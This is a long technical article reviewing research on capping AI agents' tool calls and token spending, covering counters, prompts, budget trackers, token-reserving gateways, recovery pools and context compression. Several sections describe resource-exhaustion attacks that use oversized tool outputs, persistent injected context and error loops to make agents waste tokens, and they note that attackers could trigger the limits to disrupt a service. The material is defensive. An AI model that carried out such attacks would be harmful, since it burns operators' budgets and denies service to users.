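Small changes in the arguments defeat the method. With a free-text parameter, the model might try "BOND-1", then "BOND-01", "BOND_1" and "BONDING-1". None of these stations exists, so each query returns nothing. The agent is stuck, but the program counts four different calls. It could also compare results and detect four empty ones in a row, but that would not help with a search tool if each rewording of the question returned a slightly different list of pages. An enum would prevent the failure with station codes, because it would list the six valid codes for the model.

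The opposite mistake is to stop an agent that has a good reason to repeat a call. In *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls*, a developer called Jewells reported that a custom detector had done this. The test-fixing agent, for example, runs the same test command before and after its edit, and it needs the second run to find out whether the fix worked. A detector that stopped the agent at the second identical call would prevent that check, even though the fix had worked. Comparing the results of the calls helps, because the first run has three failures and the second has none.

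A gentler option is to cache the results. TanStack's AI library has a component that stores each result under the tool's name and arguments. When the model repeats a call, it gets the stored result without the tool running again. This works well if the answer can't change. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,369 tools built for a benchmark of long mathematical tasks. These tools suit caching because each is a Python function that always returns the same output for the same input.

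A cache would harm the test-fixing agent. After the edit, it would return the three old failures, and the agent would keep trying to repair code that already worked. Station figures also change during a shift, so a factory's cache would need to expire or apply only to past weeks. Even when a cache avoids running the tool again, the model still reads the stored result and decides what to do next. A stuck agent can keep repeating the same request, using one model call each time, so the program still needs a cap on model calls.

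## A hard call counter compared with instructions in the prompt

A developer who wants an agent to make fewer tool calls can limit them with a counter in the program, as Chethan did, or ask for fewer in the prompt. A counter works regardless of what the model does, but it blocks useful calls as well as useless ones. A prompt could be more selective if the model follows it and can tell which calls it needs.

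### A limit of 30 calls in a research assistant

In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tried both a hard call counter and instructions in the prompt on Munin, an open-source assistant that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. Munin gives the model about 45 tools for searching the collection, reading papers, following citations and running code.

Adding a passage to the prompt that encouraged more thorough investigation raised the median number of tool calls per query from 10.5 to 20.5, while accuracy stayed the same. The effect of a second prompt change reversed within two runs. The next change was a counter that allows 30 calls per answer and, at the limit, sends the model to a final step where it writes up what it has. The longest run fell from 43 calls to 31, and the 90th percentile fell from 40 to 30. Grounding, the share of an answer's claims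 that the retrieved passages support, changed by no more than the usual noise.

Fischer and colleagues don't explain how a run made 31 calls under a limit of 30. The most likely reason is that Munin runs most tools in parallel. If the program checks the counter only between rounds, a model that has made 29 calls can request two more at once. In general, a limit of N then allows up to N − 1 + P calls, where P is the largest number of calls in a round. An off-by-one error in the counter is less likely, because before the limit about a tenth of runs made 40 calls or more. If all of those now stopped at 31, the 90th percentile would also be 31, but it is 30. To hold the limit at exactly 30, the program would have to drop the excess calls from the last round.

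Fischer and colleagues also give no sample size for these figures, which makes "within noise" hard to interpret. Their main evaluation has 199 questions, and its accuracy varies by up to 3.5 percentage points between repeat runs. A limit that stopped 12% of runs and spoiled a quarter of those answers would lower overall accuracy by only 3 points, which is within that margin. Grounding scores might not fall at all, because every claim in an incomplete answer can still be supported. An early version of the grounding measure also ignored many of the passages that the model had read, and they don't specify which version they used to test the limit.

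They conclude that developers should put such limits in code, because two prompts meant to control tool use had failed. This is reasonable for the counter. But the only prompt they describe asked for more thorough work, so it is unsurprising that the model made more calls. The result is better evidence that prompts can strongly affect tool use, and that ten extra calls per query can fail to improve accuracy.

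### Prompts that discourage calls

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that ask for fewer calls. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 2,250 test tasks at three levels of difficulty, each needing at most one tool. A model can usually solve the easy tasks without a tool, such as naming the capital of France. It can almost never do so for the hard tasks, which include questions about invented places and arithmetic in the trillions.

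The researchers gave six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families five different prompts, from one that made tools mandatory to one that banned them. With a neutral prompt, the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

To compare the other prompts with the neutral one, they define an accuracy cost per saved call:

cost = ΔAcc / (−ΔTC)

ΔAcc is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and ΔTC is the change in the average number of tool calls per task. Dividing ΔAcc by the number of calls saved per task (−ΔTC) gives the accuracy change per call saved. A value of −20 means that saving 100 calls loses about 20 correct answers. One prompt described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct on medium tasks, it lowered accuracy by 20.7 points and saved 0.86 calls per task, which gives −20.7 / 0.86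 ≈ −24.1. The value was −17.3 on easy tasks and −42.4 on hard ones.

Skipping tool calls predictably does a lot of harm on hard tasks, because the model can't solve them without the tool. The problem is that the models still skipped some of these calls. Averaged over the six models, the prompt reduced calls by 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, so the models skipped only slightly fewer calls when they needed the tool.

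Sun and colleagues write that the pattern holds across model sizes, but their largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, is an exception. It became more accurate on easy and medium tasks, and its accuracy on hard tasks fell by only 0.5. All six models are well behind the best current ones, which may follow such a prompt more selectively.

The measure can mislead when a prompt saves very few calls. On hard tasks, the prompt to use tools only if necessary did worse on this measure than the "sparingly" prompt, averaging −44.4 against −31.5. But it lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, compared with 11.1 for the "sparingly" prompt, because it hardly changed the number of calls.

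Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool had mixed results. It reduced Qwen3-14B's performance drop on easy tasks from 14.9 to 6.6, but the drop on hard tasks was still 34.7. It hurt both Llama models, which often described a tool call without writing a valid one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

The researchers' alternative, Probe&Prefill, skips the model's own explanation and reads its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt:

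1. The developer runs the model on 900 training tasks without tools and labels each task it fails as one that needs a tool.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict these labels from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.
3. For a new task, the classifier estimates the probability that the model needs a tool.
4. If the probability is below a threshold, the program starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with a sentence saying that a tool is needed. The model continues from there and can still change course.

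The classifier ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. With a threshold of 0.5, the method saved 38% of calls and reduced accuracy by 1.7 points overall, 1.6 on easy tasks and 3.4 on hard ones. Raising the threshold saves more calls, although the paper mistakenly says the opposite.

The method works only if the developer can read the hidden states, which usually means hosting an open-weight model. The Llama models also ignored some of the opening sentences, and the researchers had to force the format of the reply to regain control.

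Probe&Prefill and Munin's counter reduce different kinds of waste. Sun and colleagues' method avoids the first call when a task needs none, while Munin's counter has no effect until a run has made about 30 calls.

### Written rules on effort

A prompt can also tell the model how much work each kind of request deserves. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from 2025, describes a lead agent that hands parts of a question to sub-agents. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic wrote rules into the prompts:

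| Request | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 sub-agents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 sub-agents | No figure |

A comparison can therefore take between 20 and 60 calls. No single limit suits both of the first two rows, because a limit of 60 would let a simple question use six times its allowance, and a limit of 10 would stop every comparison before it finished. The rules let the model adjust its effort to the request, which a fixed counter can't do.

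Anthropic reports that the rules helped prevent excessive effort on simple queries, but gives no before-and-after figures. The figures it does give measure other things. On an internal test, the multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single agent, though such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

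That last figure seems to conflict with Munin's result, where twice as many calls brought no gain. The difference may be that each question in Munin's main evaluation depends on a single paper, so further searching adds little once the agent has found and read it. An agent looking for an obscure fact across the web has more to gain from another search.

Anthropic's rules may work better than "use sparingly" because they give the model numbers for different kinds of request. Neither Anthropic nor Sun and colleagues ran both prompts on the same tasks, which would test this directly.

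### Telling an agent what it has left

Developers can also combine the two approaches by enforcing a limit in code and telling the model how much of it remains. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small component called Budget Tracker for agents that search the web. After each tool result, it adds a note with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The program still ends the run when either allowance is used up.

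They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The limit applies separately to searches and page visits.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the tracker with a limit of 10 matched the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. However, the tracker cost 31% more than the ordinary agent with the same limit of 10, and was 2.5 points more accurate. Knowing its allowance led the agent to use slightly more of it and get better results.

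Some of the improvement could be chance. Raising the ordinary agent's limit from 30 to 100 added half a search per question, which is unlikely to account for a two-point gain on its own. But the effect is probably real, though small, because the tracker also improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks at a limit of 100.

Reminding an agent of its turn limit doesn't always make it finish in time. In *CodeClash* (2025), a coding competition between models, each agent gets 30 turns per round and sees the current step number and the limit after every command. Some models still often run out of turns.

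Other agents stop too early. *AgentGA* (2026) gave single agents a large allowance of scored experiments in each of 16 competitions. Fourteen of the agents stopped before using 90% of their allowance, and the median among them was 12.5%. Eleven of those fourteen found their best solution in the last fifth of the experiments they ran, which suggests that they were still improving. All fourteen had mentioned the allowance while planning, so they knew about it.

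More capable models aren't necessarily much more aware of their budgets. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more they would need, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between general ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35.

Training may help when instructions in the prompt are not enough. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within the budget they are given. For token budgets, the model is told in the prompt how many tokens remain after each step and is asked to state how many it will use in the next one.

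### Setting a ceiling from logged runs

Past runs are the obvious source for a call counter's limit. Suppose a team has logged 1,000 runs without a limit, and 800 of them succeeded. If 760 of the successful runs made 22 tool calls or fewer, then 22 is the 95th percentile, and a limit of 22 would stop the other 40.

Suppose those 40 runs made 30 calls on average, and that 90 of the 200 failed runs also went past 22, with an average of 45. The ceiling would save

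40 × (30 − 22) + 90 × (45 − 22) = 320 + 2,070 = 2,390 calls

If the runs made 12,000 calls in total, the team saves a fifth of them, but the success rate falls from 80% to 76%. The drop is slightly smaller if some of the stopped agents can already answer. By Sun and colleagues' measure, the result is −4 / 2.39 ≈ −1.7, because most of the saved calls come from runs that would have failed anyway.

This trade-off looks good overall, but the 40 lost runs are probably among the hardest tasks. If only 100 of the 800 successes were on hard tasks and all 40 losses came from that group, the ceiling would remove 40% of its successes. The team should therefore check which tasks are lost as well as how many. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a cost controller for coding agents, can also mistake a difficult but productive task for a failure loop, so it tries to redirect the agent before stopping it.

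In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) tested coding agents with a limit set at the 75th percentile of unrestricted runs and reminded the agents of it. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, with little effect on the share of software problems solved. Because the agents knew about the limit, they could adjust their work to it, so an unannounced limit at the same level might reduce the share solved more.

If the logs leave out runs that were stopped at a limit, as Kumar's data do, the 95th percentile will be too low, and so will a ceiling based on it.

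The same thing happens if a team keeps updating its ceiling from runs that the previous ceiling cut short. Each update cuts off another 5% of the remaining successes. After five updates, only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the original successful runs would fit under the ceiling, even if the tasks and the model had not changed. To avoid this, the team could let a small random sample of runs continue to a much higher limit and calculate the percentile from those.

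A call limit also needs to allow for the extra calls agents make when tools fail. On the main evaluation, Munin's agents averaged about seven to nine calls per question. When Fischer and colleagues deliberately broke some of the search tools, the average rose from 8.6 to between 13.9 and 16.1, and every query still got an answer. A limit of 12 calls, though well above the usual average, would have stopped many of those runs.

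For some tasks, the program can look for signs that the work is done instead of counting calls. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that a coding agent typically ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, mostly for further tests and cleanup. They tried a rule that stops the agent once its tests have passed twice on the same code. In 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point, though the results did not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Prompting the agent to stop did not work, but training it to imitate the rule cut costs by 30% with a loss of 1.2 points.

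### Ceilings for longer runs

Agents now routinely do work that needs far more than Chethan's three rounds. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), current models repair robot programs, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Code with a cap of 80 turns. Median session length in the eight Claude Code setups ranged from 31 to 47 turns, so a cap of 30 would have stopped at least half of the sessions in each setup. The other two setups used OpenAI's Codex, which had no turn cap, and their medians were 22 and 28 tool actions. The single agents in *AgentGA* made a median of 209 model calls.

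Models that took more turns did not reliably get better results. In the robotics study, DeepSeek V4 took the most turns and improved its score by 6 points, while GPT-6 Sol gained 20 points in sessions of about three minutes. A limit that suits one model can therefore be far too low or too high for another.

The number of calls also depends on the program around the model. *EET* (2026) compares coding agents that all use GPT-5-mini. On the same benchmark, Trae Agent made 58,607 model calls and solved 66.2% of the tasks, while Mini-SWE-Agent made 7,250 calls and solved 55.6%. A team that changes either the model or the program should measure its runs again before keeping an old call limit.

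Developers can also make the limit adjustable. Gao and Peng tested a version that extends the limit when an agent needs more turns, and it did better than the fixed limit. *EET* uses a strict form of this as a baseline, in which the agent starts with the 25th percentile of past run lengths and can get one extension, to the 50th. Even after the extension, an agent working at its usual pace would run out of turns on about half of its tasks.

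A more forgiving limit pauses the agent. In a July 2026 guide, Anthropic describes a spending cap for agents that run on its servers. When a session reaches the cap, it pauses, and the developer can raise or remove the cap. If that decision needs a person, a run that pauses overnight will wait until morning.

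## Limits on calls and limits on tokens when tools misbehave

A limit on turns controls token use only loosely, because one turn can use far more tokens than another. If an agent gets n turns and the model can write at most M tokens in each, its total output is at most n × M. With 40 turns and M = 16,384, the ceiling is 655,360 tokens. Ordinary runs stay far below this, but the turn limit would not stop a run that came close.

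That figure also leaves out input. On most models, the prompt and reply share a context window of W tokens, so a run of n model calls can use up to n × W tokens. With a window of 200,000 tokens, 40 model calls could use 8 million.

A single overlong tool result can greatly increase the input tokens a model reads without adding any calls, so a call counter would not show the increase. Suppose an agent with a 5,000-token prompt makes four tool calls in sequence, and each returns 2,000 tokens. The model reads 45,000 input tokens in total, including those it reads to write the final answer. If the first result is 50,000 tokens long instead, the model reads the extra 48,000 tokens at each of the four remaining steps, and the total rises to 237,000.

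*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker could also cause waste deliberately, by making agents use up their whole allowance while still completing the task. In one case, an agent made 200 calls instead of 5. A team that monitored only success rates would miss the waste.

Security guidance has started to reflect the problem. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on LLMs. In the current edition, published in August, "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, OWASP no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient and now recommends cost controls that take tokens into account, along with spending caps and circuit breakers for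 agents. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to recorded incidents, so the rise mostly reflects practitioners' concerns.

Microsoft points out in an article on controlling the cost of agents that most cost controls check one model request at a time, but an agent run consists of many. To prevent overspending, a program has to add up the cost of the whole run and act before it ends, since the bill arrives too late.

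### A token budget for each subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does this. It is meant for services such as customer support, where the operator controls the host, the program around the model. The host divides a task into subtasks, gives each a token budget, checks every call against that budget, and keeps a reserve for subtasks it has to interrupt.

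Before a run starts, the host loads a fixed plan that specifies the subtasks, the tools allowed in each, and which subtasks depend on others. For a refund, the agent might have to find the order, confirm that it qualifies, and then issue the payment. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the result in the company's own records. It does not accept the model's claim to have finished, or a tool result containing the word "completed", as proof. The agent can start the next subtask only after the check succeeds.

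The agent can change its approach within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks to the plan. Otherwise, it could get more tokens by inventing new work.

Between subtasks, the host replaces the old conversation with a short set of facts, which it compiles by fixed rules without calling a model. The model then doesn't have to reread every earlier tool result. For example, a run with twelve model calls, a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000-token results would use 192,000 input tokens as one continuous conversation. Splitting it into three subtasks of four calls, with a 500-token set of facts passed on each time, would reduce that to 100,000.

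Each subtask gets its budget only once, however often the agent retries or replans. To set the amount, the host uses past runs without attacks. It finds the most token-hungry subtask in each training task, takes the 95th percentile of those figures, and adjusts it according to how well the same method predicted tasks that it had not used. The budget is then

B = 1.02 × max(Ŷ, q₁)

where Ŷ is the adjusted estimate and q₁ is the most that the subtask's first model call could use. Because Ŷ is the same for every subtask in a domain, a simple lookup usually gets as large a budget as the hardest step.

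The adjustment is hard to reconcile with the experiments. It treats an unfinished training task as needing an infinite budget, and it fails if more than about 5% of training tasks are unfinished. In the banking domain, which had 58 training tasks, the formula allows only one unfinished task, yet the agents succeeded on only 45% to 50% of the banking test tasks. The formula also needs at least 19 training tasks, and one small domain had three. Chen and colleagues report results for both domains without explaining how they set the budgets. They may have rerun the banking tasks until they had enough complete runs, but reruns would not give the smaller domain more tasks.

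### Reserving tokens before each call

Every model call and tool call goes through a part of the host called the gateway. Before a model call, the gateway calculates the most that the call could use:

quote = input tokens + maximum output tokens

Before each call, the gateway reserves enough tokens from the subtask's budget for the input and the maximum output, and refuses the call if the budget can't cover them. After the reply arrives, it deducts the tokens actually used and returns the rest. For example, the gateway reserves 22,000 tokens for a call with 6,000 input tokens and a maximum output of 16,000. If the model writes 500 tokens, the gateway deducts 6,500 and returns 15,500.

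Reserving tokens prevents the overshoot possible with Strands and Pydantic's library, even when an agent makes several model calls in parallel. If a subtask has 30,000 tokens left, two calls that could each use 22,000 can't both start. A program that checked each call against the balance without reserving anything would allow both.

The drawback is that a subtask needs a larger budget than it will spend. If only 20,000 tokens were left, the gateway would refuse the example call, even though the call would use only 6,500. Lowering the maximum output would make more of the budget usable but could cut off a long answer.

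The host also sets a token limit, H, for the whole run. At any moment,

H = spent + reserved + left in subtask budgets + unassigned + left in the recovery pool

Moving tokens from one category to another doesn't change the total, so the run can't exceed H unless a call exceeds its quote. Chen and colleagues don't give the values of H they used, so their results show how many tokens the agents used on average but not how tight the guaranteed maximum was.

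Running a tool doesn't use model tokens directly, so the gateway separately limits how many tool calls are made, how long each can run and how much text each can return. It also checks for repeated calls and for stretches of work that change nothing in the company's records.

In the experiments, Chen and colleagues allowed 100 model calls per run and, for one of the models, up to 16,000 output tokens per call. Those two limits would permit 1.6 million output tokens by the n × M formula. The average run without an attack used about 180,000 tokens, including input.

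### A recovery pool that cannot be refilled

When a subtask runs out of tokens, gets stuck in a loop, or has a tool fail temporarily, the host stops normal work and can try to rescue the subtask with tokens from a recovery pool. The host sets aside a tenth of the run's token limit, H, for this pool at the start, so a run with a limit of 500,000 tokens would have 50,000 for recovery. All subtasks share the pool, and a run gets at most three recovery attempts.

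Before a retry, the host checks what the agent has already done. If the connection failed during a refund, for example, the host checks whether the payment went through. If it did, the agent must not repeat it. If the host can't tell, it doesn't allow a retry, because the customer might receive the money twice. If a retry is safe, the model gets a fresh context built from confirmed facts, without the suspect tool output.

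The recovery pool resembles a circuit breaker's half-open state, since both allow a cautious retry after a failure. But a breaker doesn't limit the number of retries, so a tool that keeps failing and recovering can use additional tokens in every cycle. In Chen and colleagues' system, a successful recovery lets the agent finish the interrupted subtask but doesn't restore the tokens or the attempt it used.

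A breaker keeps an agent from overloading a failing service, while the recovery pool limits what the operator spends on retries. An agent that depends on unreliable tools could use both.

### Tests with and without attacks

Chen and colleagues tested their system on 127 tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated customers with needs such as flight bookings, retail orders and phone service. The comparison agent had the same plan of subtasks but no subtask budgets, gateway or recovery pool.

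Without attacks, the defence had little effect on success rate or average token use. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the success rate was 0.76 with or without the defence. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was 0.83 without the defence and 0.86 with it, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be chance. Average token use changed by less than 2% with either model. Replacing the conversation between subtasks therefore saved far fewer tokens overall than the twelve-call example might suggest, although the Qwen agent used 20% fewer tokens on banking tasks with the defence.

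Three kinds of attack then increased the agents' token use: oversized tool outputs, extra text that stayed in the context, and repeated tool errors. The table shows the results with Qwen at the heaviest level of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Tokens saved | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points |
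| Persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points (57% to 43%) |
| Error loops | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points (43% to 48%) |

The saving under error loops is small partly because the attack added few tokens. The unprotected agent used 179,400 tokens per task without an attack, so the errors added 38,900. With the defence, they added 27,400, about 30% fewer. By the same measure, the defence removed about 65% of the extra tokens from persistent context and 96% of those from oversized output. The defence is therefore much better at containing one huge result than a series of small failures.

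At the heaviest level of persistent context, the defence reduced token use and the success rate by about the same proportion. Dividing average token use by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per successful task without the defence and 495,000 with it. At the three lighter levels, the protected agent succeeded about as often as the unprotected agent or slightly more often.

The defence had a similar effect on cost with DeepSeek, saving about 74% under the largest outputs. But at the heaviest level of error loops, it lowered DeepSeek's success rate, whereas it had raised Qwen's.

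Chen and colleagues also tested the Qwen agent without the recovery pool. These figures combine all levels of each attack:

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Share of recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| Oversized output | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| Error loops | 55% | 31% | 32% |

This design needs recovery to work. Without it, the agent completed only 21% of tasks under persistent context, while the unprotected agent completed 57% at the heaviest level. A strict budget can therefore harm the service more than the attack it is meant to contain, and an attacker could disrupt the service just by triggering the limits.

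It is less clear how much the subtask budgets contribute, because the recovery pool is the only part that Chen and colleagues removed separately. A simple limit on the length of tool results might have prevented most of the extra token use from oversized output, but they did not test an agent with that limit alone. Until someone does, developers concerned mainly about huge results have good reason to try the simple limit first.

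### What the operator has to trust

The guarantee holds only if the host and gateway work correctly and the agent can't bypass them. The operator must therefore keep the passwords and keys for models and tools out of the agent's reach. The model provider also has to enforce the maximum output and report usage accurately. If a call uses more tokens than its quote, the gateway ends the run, but by then the run may already have exceeded the limit.

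The host also needs reliable records to check whether the agent has completed a subtask. An order database can show that a customer received a refund. Such a check is much harder to write for a research assistant like Munin, because no database can confirm that an answer covers all the relevant papers. Someone also has to write the plan of subtasks in advance for each kind of request. The design therefore suits routine business processes much better than open-ended work.

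### Limiting what stays in the context

Another defence reduces the cost of old tool results by controlling whether the model reads them again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, compared three ways for the host to handle earlier results:

- **Keep** them in full.
- **Delete** them and leave only a note of where they came from.
- **Compress** them into short summaries of facts, which the program writes by fixed rules without a model call.

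The experiment used twelve tasks of each of two types, with models from two providers. In one type, the tool results contained a lot of unnecessary text. Keeping the full results cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than the alternatives, depending on the provider and the alternative. The summaries cost about 17% less than the full results with one provider and 23% less with the other. The difference in cost was smaller than the difference in input tokens because caching made the repeated text cheaper.

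In the other type of task, the agent needed information from earlier results. With summaries, it succeeded on 10 of 12 tasks with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, but with deletion, on only 2 of 12 with each. Deleting old results is therefore a poor way to save money on tasks that build on earlier steps.

The summaries worked well on tasks with clearly defined facts, which a program can extract by rule. They might work less well for an agent reading scientific papers, where a detail can seem unimportant until a later paper contradicts it. The host could keep the full text outside the context and let the agent look it up again, but each lookup would use another tool call.

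Zhang and colleagues add four limits, which the host checks before it sends a tool result back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the moderate ones are:

| What the host limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn, 50,000 per session |
| Prompt growth between turns | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if growth exceeds 2,000 tokens |
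| Tool use | 5 consecutive turns with tools, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 |

When they applied the limits to recordings of 41 attacks, each of the three settings would have stopped every attack. The growth limit triggered first in 40 of the 41, and it triggered falsely in only two of 1,050 ordinary runs. However, recorded attacks can't be adapted to the limits, and a real attacker might keep the growth just below the threshold. The other three limits are meant for such cases.

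These limits belong in the host, because only the host has information about what the task requires and how much the user has agreed to spend. Zhang and colleagues also looked for similar protections in 95 public tool servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. Seventeen servers had at least one such protection, and only one server limited cost. This is weak evidence of how well agents are protected, since their hosts may have their own limits.

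The limit on consecutive turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn, and Chethan's limit of three rounds would have stopped them sooner. Zhang and colleagues then changed their turn limit to apply only when the retained context was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But Zhang and colleagues designed the rule using the same 60 workflows, so it may do less well on others.

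The spending limit also interrupted useful work. In a separate test of 24 workflows with the other three limits turned off, agents with a fixed limit of $0.10 completed 13. The limit stopped nine others, each after it had reached nine of its ten milestones. With a limit that rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the host verified progress, agents completed 22. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the larger budget alone could explain the improvement.

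The higher limit also reduced the cost per completed workflow from about 18 cents to 12, although the average cost per run rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents.

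## Choosing one option from a hundred

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) tested models on lists of up to 100 options and found that accuracy can fall a long way, depending on what the wrong options are. Chethan had assumed that models choose as accurately from long lists of allowed values as from short ones.

### One misspelled sentence

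Each question lists 4, 10, 20, 50 or 100 Korean sentences, one of which has a spelling or spacing error, and the model replies with the number of that sentence. A typical error is a space between a noun and a particle that should be attached to it, which splits the Korean phrase for "than a train" into two words.

Lee and Son used the same 30 misspelled sentences as targets throughout and changed only the correct sentences around them. They ran 1,000 trials for each target and list size, drawing new correct sentences and shuffling the order each time. That gives 30,000 answers per model at each list size.

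Lee and Son sorted the sentences into four levels of difficulty, based mainly on length and grammatical complexity. The distractors came from either an easy pool, which contains the two lower levels, or a full pool, which contains all four. Lee and Son labeled the sentences with three Korean spell checkers and kept only those on which all three agreed.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

A random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 1% of the time with 100, so raw accuracy would fall a little even if a longer list did no harm. Lee and Son therefore also report chance-normalized accuracy:

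NA = (A − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Here A is the raw accuracy. A model that guesses at random scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. With 100 options from the full pool, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a raw accuracy of 0.8574, which becomes (0.8574 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 0.8560. The correction is larger for short lists. With four options, EXAONE 4.0's raw accuracy of 0.812 becomes 0.749.

The formula matches a simple picture in which a model knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses among the N options on the rest. The model's raw accuracy is then a + (1 − a)/N, and its chance-normalized accuracy is *a* at every list size. If chance-normalized accuracy falls as the list grows, rarer lucky guesses cannot be the only cause.

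To measure that fall, Lee and Son define the Bubble Index:

BI = 1 − NA₁₀₀ / NA₄

A model that does equally well on both lists scores 0. EXAONE 4.0 scores 1 − 0.131 / 0.749 ≈ 0.82 in the full pool. The formula also includes a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

The name reflects the view that a high score on four options can be a bubble that overstates what the model knows. But a hundred-option list also has 33 times as many distractors that the model could mistake for the error, which makes the question harder. Whichever view is right, a developer with 100 stations needs to know the accuracy at 100 options.

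### The easy pool and the full pool

The table shows raw accuracy for the five models. The last three come from the Korean companies SK Telecom, Naver and LG.

| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options | Bubble Index, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.98% | 98.98% | 98.8% | 85.7% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% | 0.26 |
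| A.X 4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% | 0.34 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% | 0.77 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.82 |

When the number of options rose from 4 to 100, three of the five models lost less than three points in the easy pool, but every model lost at least 13 in the full pool. Results with four options also predicted results with 100 poorly. HyperCLOVA X Think was 3.6 points ahead of A.X 4.0 with four options and 35 points behind with 100.

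The easy pool may be easy partly because some targets unintentionally stand out. Its distractors come only from the two lower levels, but its targets are the same 30 as in the full pool, so some targets could be longer and more complex than every distractor on the list. A model might pick them out without noticing the error.

The full pool may make the best models look worse than they are. Lee and Son had about 750 sentences. If one distractor contained an error that all three spell checkers missed, it would appear in 99/750 ≈ 13% of the hundred-option lists but only 0.4% of the four-option lists, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong. A few such sentences could explain much of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 13-point drop, though not EXAONE's collapse.

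The 1,000 trials give precise estimates for these 30 targets, but less precise ones for spelling errors in general. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's chance-normalized accuracy is 0.856, with a 95% interval of 0.835 to 0.875 if only the trials vary, and 0.767 to 0.945 when variation across targets is included. An appendix table lists the model's raw accuracy as 82.7% instead of 85.7%, with no explanation.

### Drift toward the top of the list

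The two weakest models tended to choose sentences near the top of the list. With 100 options from the full pool, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the target appeared there. The excess was 31 points for EXAONE and less than 3 for the other three models. About 70% of HyperCLOVA's answers and 60% of EXAONE's were among the first 20 sentences, and about 2% were among the last 20.

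These models' accuracy therefore fell as the target moved down the list, by about 7 points for HyperCLOVA and 5 for EXAONE for each tenth of the list.

In the easy pool, where the lists were just as long, the excess in the first ten places was only 9 points for HyperCLOVA and 2 for EXAONE, so the drift seems to occur mainly when a model can't tell the options apart. But position still mattered for EXAONE in the easy pool, where it did worse on targets later in the list.

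Uneven shuffling may have slightly lowered both models' scores. In the easy pool, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found 99% of the targets, and fewer than 12% of its answers were among the first 20 sentences, so at most 13% of the targets were there. Even shuffling would have put 20% there. If the full pool had the same placements, a model that favors early options had fewer chances to be right.

In a factory, a drifting model would query the first few stations on the list too often.

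### List size and text length

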